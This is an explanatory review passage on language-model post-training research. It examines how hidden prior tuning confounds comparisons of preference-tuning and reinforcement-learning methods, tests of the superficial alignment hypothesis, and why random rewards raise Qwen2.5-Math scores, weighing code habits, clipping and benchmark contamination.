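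Researchers also cannot correct for exposure by assuming that it always raises scores. In *Insights into Alignment*, Saeidi, Verma and colleagues (2024) applied DPO to the base model Mistral 7B, once directly and once after instruction tuning. The directly tuned model scored 36.0 on the mathematics test GSM8K, while the one with earlier instruction tuning scored 30.6.

### Two methods on the same base model

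Using one base model for both methods removes the exposure effect if prior tuning changes both scores by the same amount c, because

[Y(A,0) + c] − [Y(B,0) + c] = Y(A,0) − Y(B,0).

Chan and colleagues' doubt about base models' scores doesn't affect this comparison, because those scores cancel.

If prior tuning helps one method more than the other, part of its effect remains. That part is the interaction:

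[Y(A,1) − Y(B,1)] − [Y(A,0) − Y(B,0)].

In the example it is 5 − (−10) = 15 points, enough to reverse the ranking. (It equals A's false lead in the previous comparison only by coincidence.)

*Priming Base Models for Agentic Post-Training* reports a nearly constant shift. The researchers gave a midtrained model and its control the same instruction tuning, followed by 20 steps of reinforcement learning. On SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs, the midtrained model led by 2.0 points before the reinforcement learning and 2.6 after it. But this was a single run, and it was too short to change either model's score much, so reinforcement learning had little effect for midtraining to alter.

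Saeidi and colleagues' experiment is a better test for interactions, because they applied four preference-tuning methods both with and without earlier instruction tuning. The instruction data consisted of 200,000 dialogues generated by GPT-3.5 Turbo. This tuning was declared, but developers and web crawlers put similar text into base models. Two of the methods were DPO and IPO, a variant designed to reduce overfitting. On GSM8K they scored:

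| Method | Without instruction tuning | With instruction tuning |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 36.0 | 30.6 |
| IPO | 19.9 | 31.3 |

DPO's lead of 16 points became a deficit of 0.7, an interaction of about 17 points. On TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions, IPO beat a method called CPO by 2.2 points without instruction tuning and lost by 3.7 with it. The paper reports no repeated runs, so the small leads may be due to chance, but chance is a less likely explanation for the loss of a 16-point lead. A fourth method, KTO, had the highest GSM8K score both with and without instruction tuning.

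### Why prior tuning affects methods differently

#### Ceilings

A refusal rate can't exceed 100%, so a base model that already refuses often leaves less room for improvement. Suppose that method m corrects a fixed share r of the failures that remain in the base model. Then

Y(m,e) = Y(none,e) + r(m) · [1 − Y(none,e)],

and the difference between two methods is

Y(A,e) − Y(B,e) = [r(A) − r(B)] · [1 − Y(none,e)].

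If method A corrects half of the base model's failures to refuse and method B corrects three-quarters, B leads by 22.5 points when the base model refuses 10% of requests, but by only 13.75 points when it refuses 45%. The gap shrinks by more than a third even though each method corrects the same share of failures as before. A study with few test questions might miss the smaller gap.

In this model, a ceiling can shrink one method's lead over another but can't reverse it, so reversals must have some other cause. Li found a reversal while comparing methods on Qwen2.5 models of different sizes. Instruction tuning on GSM8K problems raised the 1.5-billion-parameter model's score by 23.2 points, but it raised the score of the 7-billion-parameter model, which started at 75.8, by only 0.6. SimPO, a variant of DPO, was the worst of the methods trained on fixed data at 1.5 billion parameters, but at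 7 billion it gained 10.0 points and came first.

Li attributes the reversal to model size, and every run began from a model that Alibaba had already tuned, so the result doesn't measure the effect of prior tuning. The reversal also depended on how strictly the test was scored. With looser rules for extracting the answer, SimPO's score at 7 billion parameters falls by 4.9 points and instruction tuning's rises by 3.9, which cuts SimPO's lead from 9.4 points to about 0.6. A base model can easily learn an answer format from instruction data, so prior tuning could create or remove such a lead.

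#### Learning from the model's own samples

In instruction tuning, the training data supplies the good response. In reinforcement learning, the model has to produce it first. The program samples several responses to each prompt, scores them, and makes the higher-scoring ones more likely. In GRPO, a common version, it scores each response relative to the others for the same prompt, so a prompt teaches nothing if all of them get the same reward. If a response is good with probability p, the chance that k samples include both good and bad ones is

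1 − pᵏ − (1 − p)ᵏ.

If a model shows a behaviour with probability p, the chance that eight samples include both some that show it and some that don't is 0.8% when p is 0.1%, 57% when p is 10%, 99% when p is 45%, and 8% when p is 99%. Prior tuning that makes a rare behaviour common can therefore turn reinforcement learning from ineffective to effective, while even more prior tuning leaves little to learn.

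How much reinforcement learning helps can depend on what a model saw in pretraining. *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (2025) varied the number of hard problems in pretraining. Reinforcement learning helped most when this exposure was limited but not negligible, adding more than 22 points on problems harder than any in pretraining. A problem counted as solved if any of 128 attempts succeeded. The gain was modest when pretraining already covered much of the material. *The Coverage Principle* (2025) gives a theoretical reason why too little exposure limits the gain: post-training can succeed only if the pretrained model gives enough probability to good responses.

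Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models*, controlled prior exposure by training some models to produce a line from a film and leaving others unmodified. They then rewarded all the models for producing the line, using either a sparse reward, given only for the whole line, or a dense reward, which gave partial credit for text that came close.

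The unmodified Qwen3-1.7B produced the line 0.5% of the time. Sparse rewards raised this to 10%, and dense rewards to nearly 50%. The exposed version started at 14% and reached 98.7% with sparse rewards. Dense rewards did worse on it, probably because they also gave credit for near misses. The two reward types therefore ranked in opposite order on the two models, as in the invented example.

Clay and colleagues repeated the experiment on one problem from a mathematics competition, this time giving partial credit for correct intermediate steps. The share of correct answers was:

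| Reward | Unmodified model | Exposed model |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.9% | 26.6% |
| Sparse | 10.2% | 85.9% |
| Dense | 92.2% | 86.7% |

A researcher using the exposed model would conclude that the kind of reward makes almost no difference, although dense rewards lead by 82 points on the unmodified model.

These are toy tasks, and the unmodified model in the mathematics experiment was an instruction-tuned Qwen2.5, so it was far from a clean baseline. The exposure also consisted of training on the answer itself, which is closer to benchmark contamination than to ordinary prior tuning. But the mechanism doesn't depend on how the model learned to produce an output, because reinforcement learning can only reward what the model produces. This mechanism may also help explain why some Qwen models improve at mathematics even with random rewards.

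#### Penalties for moving away from the starting model

Many methods, like RLHF, penalise a model for drifting from its starting point. With a penalty of strength β, and a reward of 1 for a refusal and 0 for anything else, the ideal solution for RLHF becomes

odds of refusal after tuning = odds before tuning × exp(1/β).

If the multiplier is 9, a clean base that refuses 10% of requests ends at 50%, and an exposed base that refuses 45% ends at 88%. A rival method that has no penalty and reaches 75% from either start would win by 25 points on the clean base and lose by 13 on the exposed one. These numbers are also invented, but they show that a penalty can reverse a ranking even when the training data is the same.

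Among preference-tuning methods, DPO, IPO and KTO penalize the model for moving away from its starting point during training, while SimPO and CPO do not. This penalty can't fully explain how prior tuning interacts with the choice of method, however. On a test of conversation, Saeidi and colleagues found that DPO and IPO did poorly without earlier instruction tuning, while CPO and KTO did about as well without it as with it, even though KTO has the penalty.

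### Does the effect on a clean base matter?

One objection is that nobody will use these methods on clean base models. Runwal, Agrawal and colleagues (2026) note in *PRISM* that leading models now include midtraining, and their results suggest this is because it makes reinforcement learning more effective. When they applied reinforcement learning directly to several base models, most scored near zero on AIME, a hard mathematics competition. When they midtrained the models first, on about 27 billion tokens of web text, reasoning and some chat data, the average score on six reasoning tests rose from under 12 to between 29 and 42.

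*Primitives and Paths* (2026) suggests choosing midtraining data for the skills that later reinforcement learning will need. On this view, developers want the two stages to interact, and an experiment that removes the interaction measures a situation that won't arise.

The objection is right about some claims and wrong about others, because Y(A,1) − Y(B,1) and Y(A,0) − Y(B,0) answer different questions. Each kind of claim needs its own comparison:

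| Claim | Comparison needed |
|---|---|
| A is the better choice for this exposed model | Y(A,1) − Y(B,1) |
| A improves this exposed model | Y(A,1) − Y(none,1) |
| A can teach the behaviour to a model that has had no assistant training | Y(A,0) − Y(none,0) |
| Prior tuning and A together produce this much of the behaviour | Y(A,1) − Y(none,0) |
| A is better than B in general | Y(A,e) − Y(B,e) for several kinds and amounts of prior tuning |

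In the refusal example, a developer with the exposed base should choose A. A scientist would be wrong to conclude from the same experiment that A is better at teaching refusal, because B teaches more of it to a model that starts with little. Testing claims about where a behaviour comes from, or how little training is enough to create it, also requires a clean base. Practical relevance can't justify comparing A on an exposed base with B on a clean one, because no developer faces that choice.

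If both methods score near zero on a base model without prior tuning, as reinforcement learning often did in Runwal and colleagues' tests, the comparison gives little evidence about which is better. Researchers may then need a base model with a small, known amount of prior tuning.

Even a purely practical claim applies only to the kind of exposure in the experiment. Runwal and colleagues found that including science data in midtraining led to gains of 17 to 28 points on a graduate-level science test during reinforcement learning, while changing the reinforcement learning data made a difference of less than 2 points. Developers revise their midtraining mixes between releases, so a method that beats another on one exposed model may do worse than it on the next release. If the method is meant to make models refuse dangerous requests, a developer who reuses it without retesting could release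 a less safe model.

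## Claims that very little tuning is enough to make a model follow instructions

*LIMA* (Zhou, Liu et al., 2023) proposed the superficial alignment hypothesis, the best-known claim about how little training is needed to create a behaviour. The hypothesis is that a model learns almost all its knowledge and abilities in pretraining, and that alignment teaches it which format to use with users.

### LIMA and URIAL

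Zhou and colleagues fine-tuned the 65-billion-parameter version of LLaMA, Meta's first widely used base model, on 1,000 examples, with no preference tuning. They took 750 examples from Stack Exchange, wikiHow and Reddit and 50 from an existing instruction collection, and wrote the other 200 themselves. To get the style of a helpful assistant, they dropped Stack Exchange answers that were short or in the first person. On 300 new prompts, human raters judged the tuned model's response at least as good as GPT-4's 43% of the time, and at least as good as that of DaVinci003, an OpenAI model trained with RLHF, 65% of the time.

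Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023), in *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, did without training altogether. Their method, URIAL, puts a description of a helpful assistant and three sample exchanges before the user's question, about 1,000 tokens in all. OpenAI models graded the responses from 1 to 5:

| Base model | Simple template | URIAL prompt | Developer's tuned version |
|---|---|---|---|
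| Llama-2-7B | 2.90 | 4.33 | 4.47 |
| Llama-2-70B | 3.33 | 4.74 | 4.67 |
| Mistral 7B | not reported | 4.63 | 4.44 |

Lin and colleagues also had the tuned Llama-2-7B write responses and checked how the base model ranked each token. The token was the base model's first choice 77.7% of the time and among its top three 92.2% of the time. Most of the exceptions were words of style or caution, such as "However" and "sorry".

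Later work weakened the result. *Is In-Context Learning Sufficient for Instruction Following in LLMs?* (Zhao, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2024) tested URIAL on nine base models using MT-Bench, a conversation test scored out of 10. Averaged over two turns, every base model with URIAL scored below its developer's tuned version. The paper also found that much of URIAL's success came from how the program picks tokens. When the program always picked the most probable token and penalised repetition, the base model Mistral-7B-v0.2 scored 6.61 with no examples and 7.00 with URIAL.

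### Why prior tuning would give the same results

Suppose that a base model continues a text according to what kind of document it seems to be. Let λ be the probability it gives to the document being an assistant's answer to a request. Then

p(y | x) = λ · p_assistant(y | x) + (1 − λ) · p_other(y | x).

As a hypothetical example, suppose λ starts at 1% and each sample exchange in the prompt is ten times as likely in an assistant's transcript as elsewhere. Three samples multiply the odds by 1,000 and raise λ to 91%. Fine-tuning on 1,000 examples could have the same effect by changing the model's parameters. In both cases, the small intervention changes λ and can leave p_assistant unchanged.

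On this account, LIMA and URIAL are good evidence that their base models could already answer like an assistant, but not of where the models learned to do so. If the models learned from people answering each other's questions, the superficial alignment hypothesis is a discovery about human text, but if they learned from instruction data, it is close to a tautology, because the developer had already done the alignment training during pretraining. Olmo 3 Base, for instance, was trained on 1.45 million instruction examples, and adding LIMA's examples would increase that number by less than 0.1%.

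Chatbot text does not explain LIMA's own results well. *LLaMA* (2023) reports that 67% of the base model's data came from web crawls made between 2017 and 2020, before ChatGPT existed. The corpus also included a copy of Stack Exchange, with the answers to each question sorted by score. Zhou and colleagues took 400 of their examples from top-scoring Stack Exchange answers, so the base model had probably already been trained on very similar text. People wrote that text for other people, so LIMA is fairly good evidence for the more interesting version of the hypothesis.

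The case for URIAL is harder to check. Lin and colleagues state that the Llama 2 and Mistral base models "are not tuned with any instruction data". That is true of declared tuning, but Soldaini, Kinney and colleagues (2024), in *Dolma*, point out that neither developer shared its pretraining data or described it well enough for others to reproduce it. Some evidence weighs against a large effect from chatbot text. Newer base models have had more chance to learn from it, yet Zhao and colleagues report almost the same first-turn scores with URIAL for Llama-2-70B (7.61) and Llama-3-70B (7.71).

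### Training on responses without instructions

In *Instruction Following without Instruction Tuning*, John Hewitt and three colleagues at Stanford removed parts of instruction tuning that seem essential. They also repeated most of their experiments on a second base model to check for prior tuning.

Ordinary instruction tuning minimises −log p(response | instruction). In response tuning, the researchers replaced each instruction with an empty string and minimised −log p(response | empty string). The training data therefore contained good responses but not the instructions they answered. Hewitt writes in a blog post with the same title that the experiment checked an extreme case, and that the expected result was "a nonsense model".

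The two base models were Llama-2-7B and OLMo-7B-Feb2024, an early model from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2). The researchers used LIMA's data for both response tuning and ordinary instruction tuning. They then compared the results on AlpacaEval, in which a language model picks the better of two responses, with a correction for length. Each adapted model faced an instruction-tuned version of the same base, so 50% would mean equal quality. The win rates, averaged over five runs, were:

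| Change to the base model | Llama-2-7B | OLMo-7B-Feb2024 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.4% | 4.7% |
| Response tuning | 43.3% | 43.7% |
| Training on grade-school mathematics | 23.7% | 30.3% |
| Training on poetry | 22.9% | 21.9% |
| Training on short Python programs | 16.9% | 10.4% |
| Training on recipes | 14.6% | 21.5% |
| Training on chess games | 2.1% | 6.3% |
| Three hand-written rules | 24.4% | not tested |

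Response tuning did nearly as well as instruction tuning on both models. Hewitt and colleagues tested two simple explanations. One was that the words "user" and "assistant" in the chat template cued the model to follow instructions, but Llama-2-7B still won 41.8% of the time when they replaced these words with the letters A and B. The other was that some responses restate the question and so reveal the instruction. They found 99 such responses among 1,030, and after GPT-4 rewrote them, OLMo's win rate barely changed, to 43.3%.

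They proposed that a base model already knows which response fits which instruction, but considers some other text, such as another question, more likely than any good response. To test this, they took pairs of instructions and checked whether

p(response | instruction) > p(response′ | instruction),

where response′ is a good answer to a different instruction. A model that ignored the instruction would pass half the time. The base Llama-2-7B passed 80.4% of the time and its instruction-tuned version 77.4%. For OLMo, the figures were 74.5% and 74.3%.

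This fits their explanation, but the test is easy. A tiramisu recipe is more likely than advice on car insurance after any text that mentions tiramisu, whether or not the model treats that text as a request. Both a model trained only on human writing and one with a great deal of prior tuning should therefore pass often.

### One narrow task, or three rules

The narrow-task experiments tested whether a model needs to see suitable responses at all. The model trained only on poems answered in ordinary prose when asked how US states got their names. The model trained on mathematics also answered general questions, though it often added the number signs and final figure that end every solution in its training data.

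The exception was the model trained on chess, which answered almost everything with a chess game and whose win rates stayed close to those of the base models. Training in a chat template is therefore not enough by itself. Hewitt and colleagues suspect training on chess failed because nearly all games open with the same few moves, which makes the start of a response very predictable.

For the last experiment they trained nothing. They multiplied the base model's probability for each next token w by that of a tiny hand-written model:

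p(w | x) = p_base(w | x) · p_rules(w | x) / Z(x),

where Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to 1. The hand-written model gives each token a score, and a score of s multiplies the token's weight by eˢ. Its three rules are:

- The score for ending the response rises steadily, reaching 15 after 250 tokens.
- Fifteen tokens have a fixed score. Words such as "I" and "should" lose between 3 and 6 points, while list markers, headings and exclamation marks gain 1.
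- Any token already in the response loses 1.5 points, which cuts its weight by about 78%.

With all three rules, Llama-2-7B won 24.4% of the time. Removing the first rule lowered this to 10.4%, removing the second to 16.3%, and removing the third to 14.3%. No rule depends on what the user asked, so the content of the answers must come from the base model.

However, the rules contain some knowledge of how assistants write. The researchers adjusted them by hand on a separate set of 56 instructions, and lowered the probabilities of "I" and "should" because base models used these words when they wrongly declined to answer. The third rule resembles the repetition penalties that Zhou and colleagues and Lin and colleagues used when generating responses. Some of what looks like learning to follow instructions may just be avoiding loops and stopping on time.

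### What the repeat on OLMo rules out

Hewitt and colleagues accept that if developers had put instruction tuning into pretraining, "our results become less surprising". They could not exclude this for Llama 2, but OLMo's developers had stated publicly that they did not intentionally include instruction data. Response tuning worked equally well on OLMo, and four of the five narrow tasks again produced some instruction following, so deliberate inclusion can't be the whole explanation for these results. The researchers tried the three rules only on Llama 2, so it could still be the whole explanation for that result.

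The repeat doesn't rule out prior tuning in Llama 2. Each win rate compares two versions of the same base model, and prior tuning could improve both. Two base models with different amounts of prior tuning could therefore have similar win rates.

It also leaves open whether OLMo learned from chatbot answers on the web. OLMo's corpus, Dolma, takes most of its text from 25 snapshots of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. *RedPajama* (2024) lists the last of these as the first snapshot of 2023, although the label Soldaini and colleagues give for it, 2023-06, looks like June. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, so very few of the snapshots could contain its output. Earlier models' output may be there too, but the total share is probably small.

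Fine-tuning on text without instructions can still make a base model better at following them if a chatbot wrote the text. In *Non-instructional Fine-tuning*, Xie, Syu and Lee (2024) cut 80,000 web articles in two and had GPT-4 Turbo write new second halves. They fine-tuned Mistral 7B on the results, and its MT-Bench score rose from 3.73 to 7.29, above the 6.84 of Mistral's own instruction-tuned version. Fine-tuning on the original human articles lowered the score to 3.57. GPT-4 also judged the answers and may favour its own style, but fine-tuning on 10,000 articles completed by Anthropic's Claude models still raised the score to between 6.45 and 6.87.

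The experiment makes incidental chatbot text a plausible cause but doesn't prove that it is one for OLMo. Xie and colleagues trained on a concentrated set of passages after pretraining, and a few chatbot answers scattered among trillions of tokens may have much less effect.

The other possible explanation is human questions and answers in the pretraining data. Dolma contains 89 billion tokens from Reddit, about 3% of the total, besides whatever forum text the web crawl picked up. An, Kim and Kim (2024), in *Revealing the Inherent Instructability of Pre-Trained Language Models*, suggest that models learn from such threads how instructions and responses go together. Forum text belongs in a clean baseline, so if it explains the results, Hewitt and colleagues are right that pretraining teaches instruction following.

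An and colleagues independently found that response tuning works on four newer base models. Human raters accepted 84% of responses from Gemma 2 2B and 90% from Gemma 2 9B. But none of the four has a public training corpus, and both Gemma models learned from a larger teacher model, so we can't tell from this replication whether the ability to follow instructions came from human text or chatbot text.

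Ai2's *OLMo 1.7–7B* (April 2024) announced a new base model without this safeguard, two months after the release of the one in the experiment. Its corpus included the Flan instruction data, and a quality filter selected web pages partly for their resemblance to OpenHermes 2.5, the collection of mostly GPT-4 answers. Someone repeating the check on this newer model would start from a base that had already been deliberately tuned.

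### Tests from 2025 and 2026

*Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment* (2025) measures how much of an aligned model's behaviour researchers can reproduce by changing only the base model's final layer, which turns its internal state into token probabilities. This change reproduced the aligned model's safety and avoidance of toxic language, but not all of its performance in mathematics and truthfulness. Because the method compares a base model with its aligned version, if the base already had some safety training, the two would differ less and safety would look more superficial than it is.

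Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, replaced "superficial" with a quantity. For a task T, a target score δ and a model with parameters θ, they define

C(T_δ | θ) = the length of the shortest program that reaches score δ on T when it can use the model.

The program includes any examples, prompts or changes to the parameters. Nobody can compute the minimum length, so the researchers looked for short programs that work, which gives an upper limit. They define the hypothesis as the claim that a pretrained model makes this minimum small for many tasks that would otherwise need a long program. They don't specify how short the program must be or how high it must score, so no single result could refute the hypothesis.

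A program of 4,358 bits, about 545 bytes, raised Olmo 3 32B to 72.2% on GSM8K. No untuned model in the study scored above 29.6%. Following instructions took more information. Olmo 3 7B needed about 3 megabytes to reach its best score on IFEval, which checks rules such as writing only in lowercase, though this is still tiny compared with the 23.7 terabytes of its pretraining data.

Prior tuning would shorten these programs in two ways. The model might need fewer examples, and each example would take fewer bits, because the researchers compress examples using the model's own predictions. An example's compressed size in bits is its total next-token loss, with logarithms to base 2. If prior tuning raised the probability of every token from a quarter to a half, the same examples would take one bit per token instead of two.

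Vergara-Browne and colleagues partly control for this by using checkpoints from the end of the first training stage in their main experiments, before the Olmo team added instructions and reasoning in midtraining. The short programs for Olmo 3 therefore can't result from that data. But web text from the first stage may still include chatbot answers, and the study has no matched model trained without them.

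The same choice creates a problem for another of their findings, that post-training sharply reduces the program length needed for a good score. They compare a pretrained checkpoint with the final model, but in describing the data they count only the first stage as pretraining, so the comparison appears to include midtraining too. Midtraining used 150 billion tokens for Olmo 3 7B, against 45 billion in post-training, and 3.2 trillion for SmolLM3, the other model in this comparison, against 37.5 billion. The researchers warn that post-training included training data for both GSM8K and IFEval, which could explain part of the reduction. Midtraining could explain another part, and running the same test on Olmo 3 Base, the checkpoint between midtraining and post-training, would show how much.

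## Reinforcement learning results that depend on the base model

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) offers the most direct way to measure how much a result depends on the base model. Because a program sets the reward, researchers can replace the reward with random numbers, train again and see how much of the improvement remains. Most of the improvement remains when they do this with one popular family of base models.

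### How GRPO works

Most of these experiments use GRPO, short for group relative policy optimization. Each training step has four parts:

1. The current model, π_old, writes a group of G answers to one question, for example 16.
2. A program gives each answer i a reward rᵢ, usually 1 if the final result is correct and 0 if it isn't.
3. The program turns the rewards into advantages, which measure how each answer did relative to its group: Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of r) / (standard deviation of r).
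4. The program adjusts the model's parameters so that tokens from answers with a positive advantage become more likely and tokens from answers with a negative advantage become less likely.

If 4 of 16 answers are correct, each correct answer has an advantage of about 1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. Every token in an answer gets that answer's advantage, whether or not the token contributed to the result.

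The update in part 4 uses a ratio. For token t of answer i, let

ρᵢₜ = π_new(token) / π_old(token),

the token's probability after the change divided by its probability when the model wrote the answer. Training maximises

J = (1/G) Σᵢ Σₜ min[ ρᵢₜ Aᵢ , clip(ρᵢₜ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) Aᵢ ].

The clip function replaces a ratio outside the range from 1 − ε to 1 + ε with the nearest limit. With ε = 0.2, a common setting, the model gets no further credit for making a token in a good answer more than 20% more likely, or a token in a bad answer more than 20% less likely. This stops one batch of answers from changing the model too much. Some versions also divide by the length of the answer or subtract a penalty for drifting from the starting model.

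### Gains from random rewards

Many studies of RLVR start from Alibaba's Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a base model with extra training in mathematics. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained it with GRPO but assigned the rewards at random. In the paper's February 2026 version, the model's score on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, rose by 21.4 percentage points with random rewards and 29.1 points with correct ones. Random and other spurious rewards often did not improve models from the Llama 3 and OLMo 2 families.

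The June 2025 version gives the same two figures, a starting score of 49.4%, and results for four other rewards:

| What earns a reward | Gain on MATH-500 (points) |
|---|---|
| The correct answer | 29.1 |
| The model's own most common answer | 27.1 |
| The correct answer, with only one training problem | 26.0 |
| A particular wrong answer | 24.1 |
| A coin toss | 21.4 |
| Any answer inside a box, right or wrong | 13.8 |

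Shao and colleagues point out that GRPO subtracts the group's average reward, so when a coin toss decides the rewards, every answer has an average advantage of zero. If most rewarded answers are correct, most penalised answers are correct too. The share of correct answers among those rewarded therefore does not explain why random rewards work.

The effect of rewarding wrong answers is easier to explain. Many wrong answers are close to the right one and follow mostly sound reasoning. Also, the grading program can reward an answer only if the model has formatted it correctly.

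The gains were smaller on newer tests. On the 2024 AIME competition, random rewards added 10.2 points and correct rewards added 15.3. On the 2025 competition, whose problems postdate the models' training data, correct rewards had a clear advantage, and the other rewards changed the score by −0.4 to 4.5 points.

### A habit of writing code

Shao and colleagues traced part of the gain to Qwen2.5-Math-7B's existing tendency to write code when solving math problems. Before reinforcement learning, 65% of its answers to MATH-500 contained Python code, although it could not run the code and had to predict the output. Answers with code were correct 60.9% of the time, compared with only 28.0% for other answers. Training with spurious rewards raised the share of answers with code to over 90%.

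If answers with and without code had each stayed as accurate as before, raising the share with code to 95% would have added about 10 points, roughly half of the gain from random rewards. In a more detailed analysis, averaged over several kinds of reward, Shao and colleagues found that problems on which the model switched from ordinary language to code contributed 58% of the improvement. Other changes in the model's habits, such as less repetition, may explain some of the rest.

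The researchers also changed the model's use of Python directly. When they made every answer begin with a sentence proposing to use Python, the score rose from 49.4% to 64.4% without training. The same sentence cut the score of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct from 36.8% to 15.2%. In another test, they rewarded boxed answers only if the response contained no Python, and the gain from rewarding boxed answers disappeared. But rewarding wrong answers helped just as much on MATH-500 when responses containing Python earned no reward, so the use of code can't fully explain the gains.

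The two OLMo 2 models in the study show that instruction tuning can create such a habit. The base model never wrote code in its answers, but after instruction tuning it did so 98% of the time. The tuned model was right 21% of the time when it wrote code and 40% of the time when it didn't. Rewarding boxed or wrong answers made this model worse, but when the researchers also required answers without Python, the same rewards improved it by 8.9 and 5.5 points. If a developer had put that instruction data into pretraining, the habit would have been in the base model, and a researcher could have mistaken its effects for properties of the rewards.

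Nobody outside Alibaba knows where Qwen2.5-Math got its habit of using code. Nathan Lambert, one of the paper's authors, suggests in Interconnects' *Reinforcement learning with random rewards actually works with Qwen 2.5* that Alibaba may have trained it on synthetic instruction data made with mathematical tools, including MATH questions with the numbers changed. The model's behaviour fits this suggestion. It stays accurate when researchers change the numbers in familiar problems, but stops using code when they change the story. If Lambert is right, the habit came from hidden prior tuning, and training on the altered questions was also close to benchmark contamination.

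### Clipping as the cause

If random rewards push each answer up as often as down, something else must favour the code. Shao and colleagues propose that it is clipping. With random rewards, a token's advantage is equally likely to be positive or negative, so its average push depends on where its ratio stands:

| Ratio ρ | Push when A is positive | Push when A is negative | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
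| Between 1 − ε and 1 + ε | Up | Down | None |
| Above 1 + ε | None (clipped) | Down | Down |
| Below 1 − ε | Up | None (clipped) | Up |

On average, clipping therefore pulls a token back towards its earlier probability. Very likely tokens are an exception, because no probability can exceed 1. With ε = 0.2, a token that starts at 0.5 can pass both limits, at 0.4 and 0.6. But a token that starts above about 0.83 cannot pass its upper limit, so the downward pull never applies and only the upward one remains. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, give the example of a token at 0.85, which would have to reach 1.02. Random updates should then make a model's most predictable choices even more predictable, including the choice to write code.

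Shao and colleagues tested this by turning clipping off in three ways. Without clipping, code did not become more common and the score did not reliably improve. Some runs still reached high scores, and results varied widely with the random seed.

Chen, Li and colleagues reject this explanation in *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025, published at ICLR 2026). When they trained the same model with random rewards, clipping affected no more than 0.2% of tokens. They calculate that the ordinary part of the update is at least 17 times as large as the correction from clipping. In their repeated runs, the model often improved without clipping and sometimes got worse with it.

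The calculation is weaker evidence than the runs because it compares the sizes of the two parts but not their directions. With random rewards the ordinary part averages out to zero, so a much smaller part that always points the same way could still matter over hundreds of updates. The runs show that a gain is possible without clipping, but clipping may still contribute when it is on, and the runs vary too much for a handful of them to settle the question.

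Chen and colleagues confirm part of the proposed mechanism. The model's entropy fell with clipping, meaning that its answers became more predictable, and rose without it. But the score improved in some runs of both kinds, so greater predictability can't explain every gain.

### Memorised test questions

Wu and colleagues propose a simpler explanation, that Qwen benefits because it was trained on the test problems. They gave models the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem and let them continue. Qwen2.5-Math-7B reproduced the rest of the problem word for word in 54.6% of cases, and Llama 3.1 8B did so in 3.8%. Qwen also gave the correct answer to 53.6% of the cut-off problems. On a version of LiveMathBench released in May 2025, neither model completed any problem word for word.

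This is strong evidence of benchmark contamination, but it doesn't show that contamination causes the gains from random rewards. To test whether it does, Wu and colleagues needed problems no model could have memorised. They wrote a program that generates arithmetic expressions of 1 to 20 steps from whole numbers up to 100 and their fractions, squares and cubes. They called the dataset RandomCalculation.

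The answers often have many decimal places, so a model would almost never earn an all-or-nothing reward. The researchers gave partial credit instead. If the model's answer is a and the correct one is b, the reward is

r = 1 − ½ min(|a − b|, 1) − ½ min(|a − b| / |b|, 1),

leaving out a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on 700 problems with five steps, and separately on 700 with ten, and held back 300 of each for testing.

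Only accurate rewards improved the model steadily, eventually taking it past the best of 16 answers from its untrained version. Random rewards produced at most small, unstable gains on five-step problems, and these faded on ten-step ones. Reversed rewards, which favored wrong answers, quickly ruined performance.

Being good at mathematics is therefore not enough for random rewards to help. But besides being new, RandomCalculation differs from MATH-500 in that it consists of long sums with a graded reward, and a habit that helps with competition problems may be useless there. The experiment removes the memorised answers and may also remove the benefit of the habit, so its results can't distinguish between the two explanations.

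Yan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious Rewards Paradox*, looked for memorisation inside the model. They measured perplexity, which is lower when a text is more predictable to a model. As Qwen2.5-Math-7B was trained with rewards for wrong answers, the perplexity of the MATH-500 answers fell while that of the full text rose. In Llama and OLMo models, both rose. The researchers also copied internal activity from the trained model into the base model, one layer at a time. The results suggested that the model retrieves answers in layers 18 to 20. The researchers could raise or lower scores on contaminated tests by strengthening or weakening certain neurons in those layers.

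These experiments locate what training changed, but they are less conclusive about whether the model was recalling memorized answers. Yan and colleagues counted a question as leaked if the model answered it incorrectly before training and correctly afterwards. That definition would also include questions the model solved by switching to code.

Another result from Wu and colleagues fits poorly with the memorisation account. Minerva Math was one of the two tests on which spurious rewards changed scores the most, yet when Qwen2.5-Math-7B was given 60% of each Minerva problem, it completed only 0.37% of the problems exactly. The model may have seen the answers in some other form, but it had not memorised the questions as it had those in MATH-500.

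### Gains on other models and on new problems

Chen and colleagues argue that random rewards can help uncontaminated models too, provided they are strong enough. Suppose that n of G answers are correct. They define damage as the total advantage that accurate rewards would have given the correct answers, minus what random rewards give them, before dividing by the standard deviation. Its average is

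n(G − n) / G.

With 16 answers, the average damage is 4 when 8 are correct and 1.75 when 14 are correct. Random rewards should therefore do less damage to strong models, which should also train more smoothly.

However, the formula also gives 1.75 when only 2 answers are correct. This amount equals what accurate rewards would have contributed, because random rewards contribute zero on average. So the formula can explain why a strong model loses little, but not why it improves.

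The researchers gave random rewards to R1-Distill-Llama-8B, a Llama model that DeepSeek had fine-tuned on output from its reasoning model R1. Without clipping, its MATH-500 score rose from 65.6% to 76.6% within 100 steps, before training became unstable and the score crashed. The model also improved with clipping. QwQ-32B, another strong reasoning model, improved as well. The smaller Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B did not show a comparable gain, although it may be contaminated too. This conflicts with Shao and colleagues' earlier finding that the model did improve, only more slowly.

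A Llama model distilled on a teacher model's worked solutions also improved with random rewards, so the effect is not limited to Qwen base models. This doesn't rule out contamination, because Chen and colleagues report signs of it on MATH-500 in both the original Llama model and the teacher. Shao and colleagues found that ordinary Llama models, without this distillation, got worse with random rewards. Developers now include similar worked solutions in midtraining, so a base model could acquire the distilled model's response to random rewards before its release.

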